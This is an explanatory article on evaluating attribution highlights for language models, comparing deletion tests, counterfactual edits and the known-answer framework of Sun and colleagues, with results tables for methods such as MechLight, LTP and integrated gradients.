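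In the comprehensiveness test, Grad-ELLM had the highest average with all three models, but each of the other methods failed to beat random scores with at least one model. With the 70B model, for example, random scores did better than integrated gradients. Grad-ELLM's lead is also less impressive because Huang and Chan chose its number of layers by checking which number did best on these same measures. When they repeated the test with the attention weights frozen at their original values, Grad-ELLM led with only one of the two smaller models.

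Their results on short film reviews are more worrying for anyone who uses highlights. In the sufficiency test with Llama-3.1-8B, most methods beat random scores only when about 50% to 65% of the text was kept, and a highlight normally marks far fewer words than that. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the model needed more context or the methods ranked the top words in the wrong order.

### Making incomplete text familiar

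Even when a test controls the amount of text, the remaining text can be unnatural. ROAR, a 2019 method by Hooker and colleagues, addresses this by training a new model on the incomplete text each time it removes another share of the input. The new model's errors are then more likely to come from missing information than from strange wording. DeYoung and colleagues contrast their own tests with this method.

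However, the new model may not use the same clues as the original. Suppose a model relies on "Cio-Cio San" to recognise *Madama Butterfly*. If researchers delete that name from every training question, a new model can learn to use "Pinkerton" instead and do just as well. The name would then appear unimportant, although the original model relied on it.

Another option is to train a single model on texts with random gaps and then test its highlights by creating similar gaps, as Hase and colleagues' method allows. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this a requirement. Its definition of faithfulness has two conditions:

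- **Agreement:** the scores must predict the effect of a change to within a set tolerance. If a score implies that masking a word will lower the answer's logit by 2.0 and the logit actually falls by 1.8, the error is 0.2.
- **Validity:** only changes of a kind that the model encountered in training count.

The paper's own model, Steerling, meets the validity condition for masked words. It is trained on texts in which a random share of the tokens has been replaced with a mask token, and it learns to restore them. Masking "Nagasaki" therefore gives Steerling the kind of input it was trained on, while deleting the word and closing the gap, or replacing it with a vector of zeros, would not.

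This rule is sensible for new models, but it excludes most existing ones from deletion tests. Even under this rule, a model that has learned to fill gaps may guess a masked clue from the words around it, so redundant clues can still get low scores. The model may also have seen many texts with random gaps but few in which all the most informative words were missing.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) avoids gaps altogether by averaging over the words that could have appeared instead, weighting each by the probability the model assigns it in that position. For example, the average could cover the words that might complete "Which Puccini opera is set in …?"

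| Word | How likely the word is there | Probability of *Madama Butterfly* |
|---|---|---|
| Nagasaki | 0.2 | 0.90 |
| Rome | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Paris | 0.3 | 0.05 |

The weighted average is 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.22. The score for "Nagasaki" is the logarithm of the ratio of the actual probability to this average, log(0.90 / 0.22) = 1.41. Every input is now a complete question, and the most likely ones are also the most natural. But an exact calculation requires trying every token in the model's vocabulary at every position, which takes far more computation than leave-one-out.

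### Planted words and realistic edits

None of these tests has a known correct highlight to compare against. If two methods disagree about a word, for example, a deletion test can only show which highlight has the larger effect. Researchers can solve this by creating situations in which they know what the model used.

One way to test a highlighting method is to plant a shortcut. Researchers could add a meaningless word such as "zorvex" to many training questions whose answer is Brahms, and to no others. If adding "zorvex" to a new question about chemistry makes the trained model answer Brahms, they know the word caused the answer, and a faithful method should rank it first. The tests of TracLLM and ContextCite used planted instructions on the same principle, without special training. Such tests have a known right answer, but they are easy in one respect, because a planted word usually overrides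 everything else in the text. A method that finds it may still do badly when a model combines several ordinary clues.

Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, used ordinary clues instead. In one example, a model was asked whether two films were both documentaries and correctly answered "yes". Integrated gradients gave high scores to the word "documentary" in both films' descriptions, so a user would probably conclude that the model had compared the two. The researchers then made three new versions by changing the first "documentary", the second, or both to "romance". The model still answered "yes" every time, so it hadn't made the comparison.

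The general procedure has four steps:

1. State a hypothesis about the model, such as "it compares the nationalities of the two astronauts".
2. Edit the relevant words in a realistic way, for instance by changing "French" to "German", and see whether the answer changes.
3. Add up the importance scores that the relevant words had in the original text.
4. Predict that the answer will change if this total is above a threshold, and check how often the prediction is right.

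Ye and colleagues applied this to two kinds of question from HotpotQA and to SQuAD passages with misleading sentences added. In all three settings, scores for pairs of words predicted the model's behaviour better than scores for single words. This makes sense for a comparison question, whose answer depends on whether two words match. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives a similar example from fact-checking, where the name "Rodney" in a claim matters because it matches "Rodney" in the evidence, a link that colouring the words separately can't show.

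Ye and colleagues got the best results with their own variant of an existing method. Both versions calculate something like integrated gradients for the attention between each pair of words. The older version increases the attention weights from zero in all layers at once, which can distort the gradients because the weights in higher layers depend on those in lower layers. The new version changes one layer at a time and lets the model compute the others normally. In the documentary example, its highlights looked less plausible than the alternatives but predicted the model's behaviour correctly.

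These edits are more natural than deletions, though Ye and colleagues admit that a romance film about smoking is unlikely. The reported accuracy is optimistic because they used whichever threshold gave the best result. Someone looking at a single highlight has no such threshold and must guess how bright a word has to be for editing it to change the answer.

### Passages that contradict the model's memory

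*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger set of tests with known answers. These tests check whether highlights show if a model took its answer from a supplied passage or from memory.

They first asked each model a question without a passage to find its answer from memory, then supplied passages that gave a different answer. In one example, the question is where the football club Newport County has its headquarters, and the model answers "Newport" from memory. If it answers "Ankara" after reading a passage that puts the headquarters in Ankara, the answer must have come from the passage. The table shows the four scenarios.

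| Scenario | Supplied text |
|---|---|
| Conflicting | One passage that puts the club's headquarters in Ankara |
| Irrelevant | One passage that puts a wrestling company's headquarters in Santiago |
| Double-conflicting | Two passages, one that puts the club in Ankara and one that puts it in Calgary |
| Mixed | The irrelevant passage about Santiago, followed by the one about Ankara |

Sun and colleagues also reversed the order of the passages in the last two scenarios. This example isn't conclusive, because both the question and the Ankara passage contain the word "Newport". A model that answered "Newport" could have copied it instead of producing it from memory.

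The questions came from four datasets. World Capital and CounterFact have short false statements, such as one naming Valletta as the capital of Afghanistan. Fakepedia and ConflictQA have much longer passages, and those in Fakepedia are on average almost 19 times as long as the statements in World Capital. The five models were GPT2-XL, two sizes of Pythia and two of Qwen2.5, none with more than 7 billion parameters.

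Sun and colleagues compared four highlighting methods: leave-one-out (replacing each word in turn with a padding token), integrated gradients, the attention weights of one influential head in the last layer, and a new method called MechLight.

MechLight also displays the attention weights of a single head, but it can choose the head from any layer. For each head, it calculates how much the head's output directly adds to the logits of two rival answers, then takes the difference. Suppose the model answered "Ankara" rather than "Newport". One head adds 3.0 to the logit of "Ankara" and 2.9 to that of "Newport", while another adds 2.0 and 0.5. MechLight picks the second head because it favours "Ankara" by 1.5, compared with 0.1 for the first. The highlight then shows where this head attended when the model produced the answer.

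The method therefore requires the rival answer, which a user would have to find by running the model without the passage. It also leaves out indirect effects, and a later layer can cancel the chosen head's contribution.

### How well highlights identified the source

Sun and colleagues tested whether the five highest importance scores could predict where an answer came from. They measured the share of uncertainty about the source that the scores removed, from 0% for useless scores to 100% for scores that always reveal it. With one conflicting passage, leave-one-out typically removed 19.8% of the uncertainty about whether the model had used the passage or its memory. MechLight removed 16.5%, and integrated gradients and attention each removed about 9%. With an irrelevant passage, all four methods did better and MechLight overtook leave-one-out.

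When the task was to tell which of two passages the model had used, MechLight, the best method, removed 24.9% of the uncertainty, and leave-one-out removed 17.9%. If each passage is the source half the time, someone using MechLight could pick the right one at most about 78% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

Another test checked whether the highlights pointed to the answer word itself, such as "Ankara". It used the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the answer word's position in the ranking. An answer word in first place scores 1, and one in tenth place scores 0.1.

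| Method | One conflicting passage | Two conflicting passages |
|---|---|---|
| MechLight | 0.345 | 0.526 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.310 | 0.436 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.175 | varied widely |
| Attention | 0.147 | 0.162 |

A score of 0.345 could mean that the answer word usually ranks third, or that it ranks first in about a third of cases and far down the list in the rest.

Integrated gradients did well here but poorly at showing which source the model had used, perhaps because they tend to highlight a possible answer in the passage whether or not the model takes it from there. Sun and colleagues call integrated gradients and attention useless for showing how a model uses a passage. That is a little harsh, because their attention method used a single head from the last layer, and they calculated integrated gradients with only 10 points, while Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300.

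MechLight did best overall, but it often failed on long texts. On ConflictQA, all four methods had trouble ranking the answer word even among the top ten. When there were two long passages, passage position also affected the rankings. MechLight and attention tended to rank the first passage higher even when the answer came from the second, while leave-one-out and integrated gradients tended to favour the second, which was closer to the question. Sun and colleagues found the same biases after swapping the passages, but they can't say whether the models or the scoring methods caused them.

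They also looked at 50 failures from each dataset, in which the model copied its answer from the passage but the answer word wasn't among the top five highlighted words. In about a third of the failures on short texts, the highlights marked common words or punctuation. On longer texts, they often marked names or descriptions near the answer. In one passage that falsely credited Intel with creating Apple Pay, the highlights marked nearby words but not "Intel". In other cases, the highlights fell mostly on question words such as "who" and "what".

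The framework tests highlights only when the passage and the model's memory give different answers, because the difference shows researchers which source the model used. But anyone who knows both answers can then identify the source without a highlight. Users need help most when the passage and the model's memory agree, and the framework leaves those cases out. This limitation is hard to avoid because, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has a set of known right answers for them.

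### Where the rankings agree and conflict

The table brings together the main results. Higher is better except in the row for sufficiency on MultiRC.

| Test | Task | Model | Results, best first | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | MultiRC | BERT with a recurrent layer | LIME 0.213, gradient 0.077, attention 0.036, random 0.029 | DeYoung and colleagues |
| Sufficiency | MultiRC | BERT with a recurrent layer | LIME −0.079, attention 0.052, gradient 0.064, random 0.081 | DeYoung and colleagues |
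| Both deletion tests combined | SQuAD | Llama-3.1-8B | LTP 74.8, average attention 72.4, integrated gradients 61.6, gradient score 29.2, random 1.8 | Jantsch and colleagues |
| Soft comprehensiveness, controlled | Five datasets | Llama-3.1-70B | Grad-ELLM 0.420, attention 0.416, random 0.377, gradient score 0.372, integrated gradients 0.366 | Huang and Chan |
| Soft sufficiency, controlled | Five datasets | Llama-3.1-70B | Attention 0.619, integrated gradients 0.601, gradient score 0.595, Grad-ELLM 0.593, random 0.510 | Huang and Chan |
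| Uncertainty about the source removed | Two passages | Five models of up to 7B | MechLight 24.9%, leave-one-out 17.9%, integrated gradients and attention lower | Sun and colleagues |
| Rank of the answer word | One conflicting passage | Five models of up to 7B | MechLight 0.345, integrated gradients 0.310, leave-one-out 0.175, attention 0.147 | Sun and colleagues |

For the third row, Jantsch and colleagues replaced the vectors of the top-ranked tokens with zeros and measured how probable the correct answer remained. They then repeated the measurement with only the top-ranked tokens kept. The table shows the second result minus the first, which for LTP is 92.5 − 17.7 = 74.8.

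Across the tests, most methods usually beat random scores, though not reliably in the controlled comprehensiveness test. The gradient score does poorly on SQuAD, and in the same test the gradient alone, without the word's own vector, did worse than random scores (−3.3). New methods tend to score best in tests run by their inventors. LTP, Grad-ELLM and MechLight each lead at least one row of the table, but no row compares them with one another.

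Attention has the most contradictory results. It scores close to random on MultiRC, ranks second on SQuAD and ranks last at finding the answer word. This is partly because "attention" means something different in each study. DeYoung and colleagues used a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, Jantsch and colleagues averaged over many heads, and Sun and colleagues picked one head.

But the rankings conflict even within one study, because Sun and colleagues also ran deletion tests on the same highlights. With Qwen2.5-7B on Fakepedia's conflicting passages, attention had the highest comprehensiveness and MechLight the lowest, the opposite of their positions in the known-answer tests. However, the difference was less than 4%, and MechLight had the best sufficiency. With Pythia-6.9B, attention had the lowest comprehensiveness by a wide margin. Sun and colleagues suggest that the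 methods that do well in deletion tests are also the most useful for showing which source a model used, but their comprehensiveness results give this little support.

When the two kinds of test give different results about which source a model used, the known-answer tests deserve more weight because they compare a highlight with something the researchers know to be true. But a deletion test is more relevant to a question writer, who wants to know how an edit will affect the model's answer.

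### Relying on a highlight for a single answer

No method tested is reliable enough for someone to act on a single highlight without checking it. Average scores can help a developer choose a method, but they don't show whether a particular highlight is wrong. The known-answer tests used small models, short answers and facts from a single place. A method that often fails under those conditions probably won't do better when a model combines several long documents, although nobody has tested this with the same framework.

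Checking a highlight takes only a few runs of the model. Running it without the highlighted words measures the highlight's comprehensiveness, and running it with only those words measures its sufficiency. If deleting the words barely changes the answer's probability, either the model didn't rely on them or the text contains a redundant clue elsewhere.

A realistic edit is often more informative. If a model answers "Ankara" and highlights a sentence in a supplied passage, the user can change "Ankara" to "Oslo" in that sentence and ask again. If the model now answers "Oslo", that sentence almost certainly determines the answer. If it still answers "Ankara", the answer comes from another source, such as a second passage or what the model learned in training.
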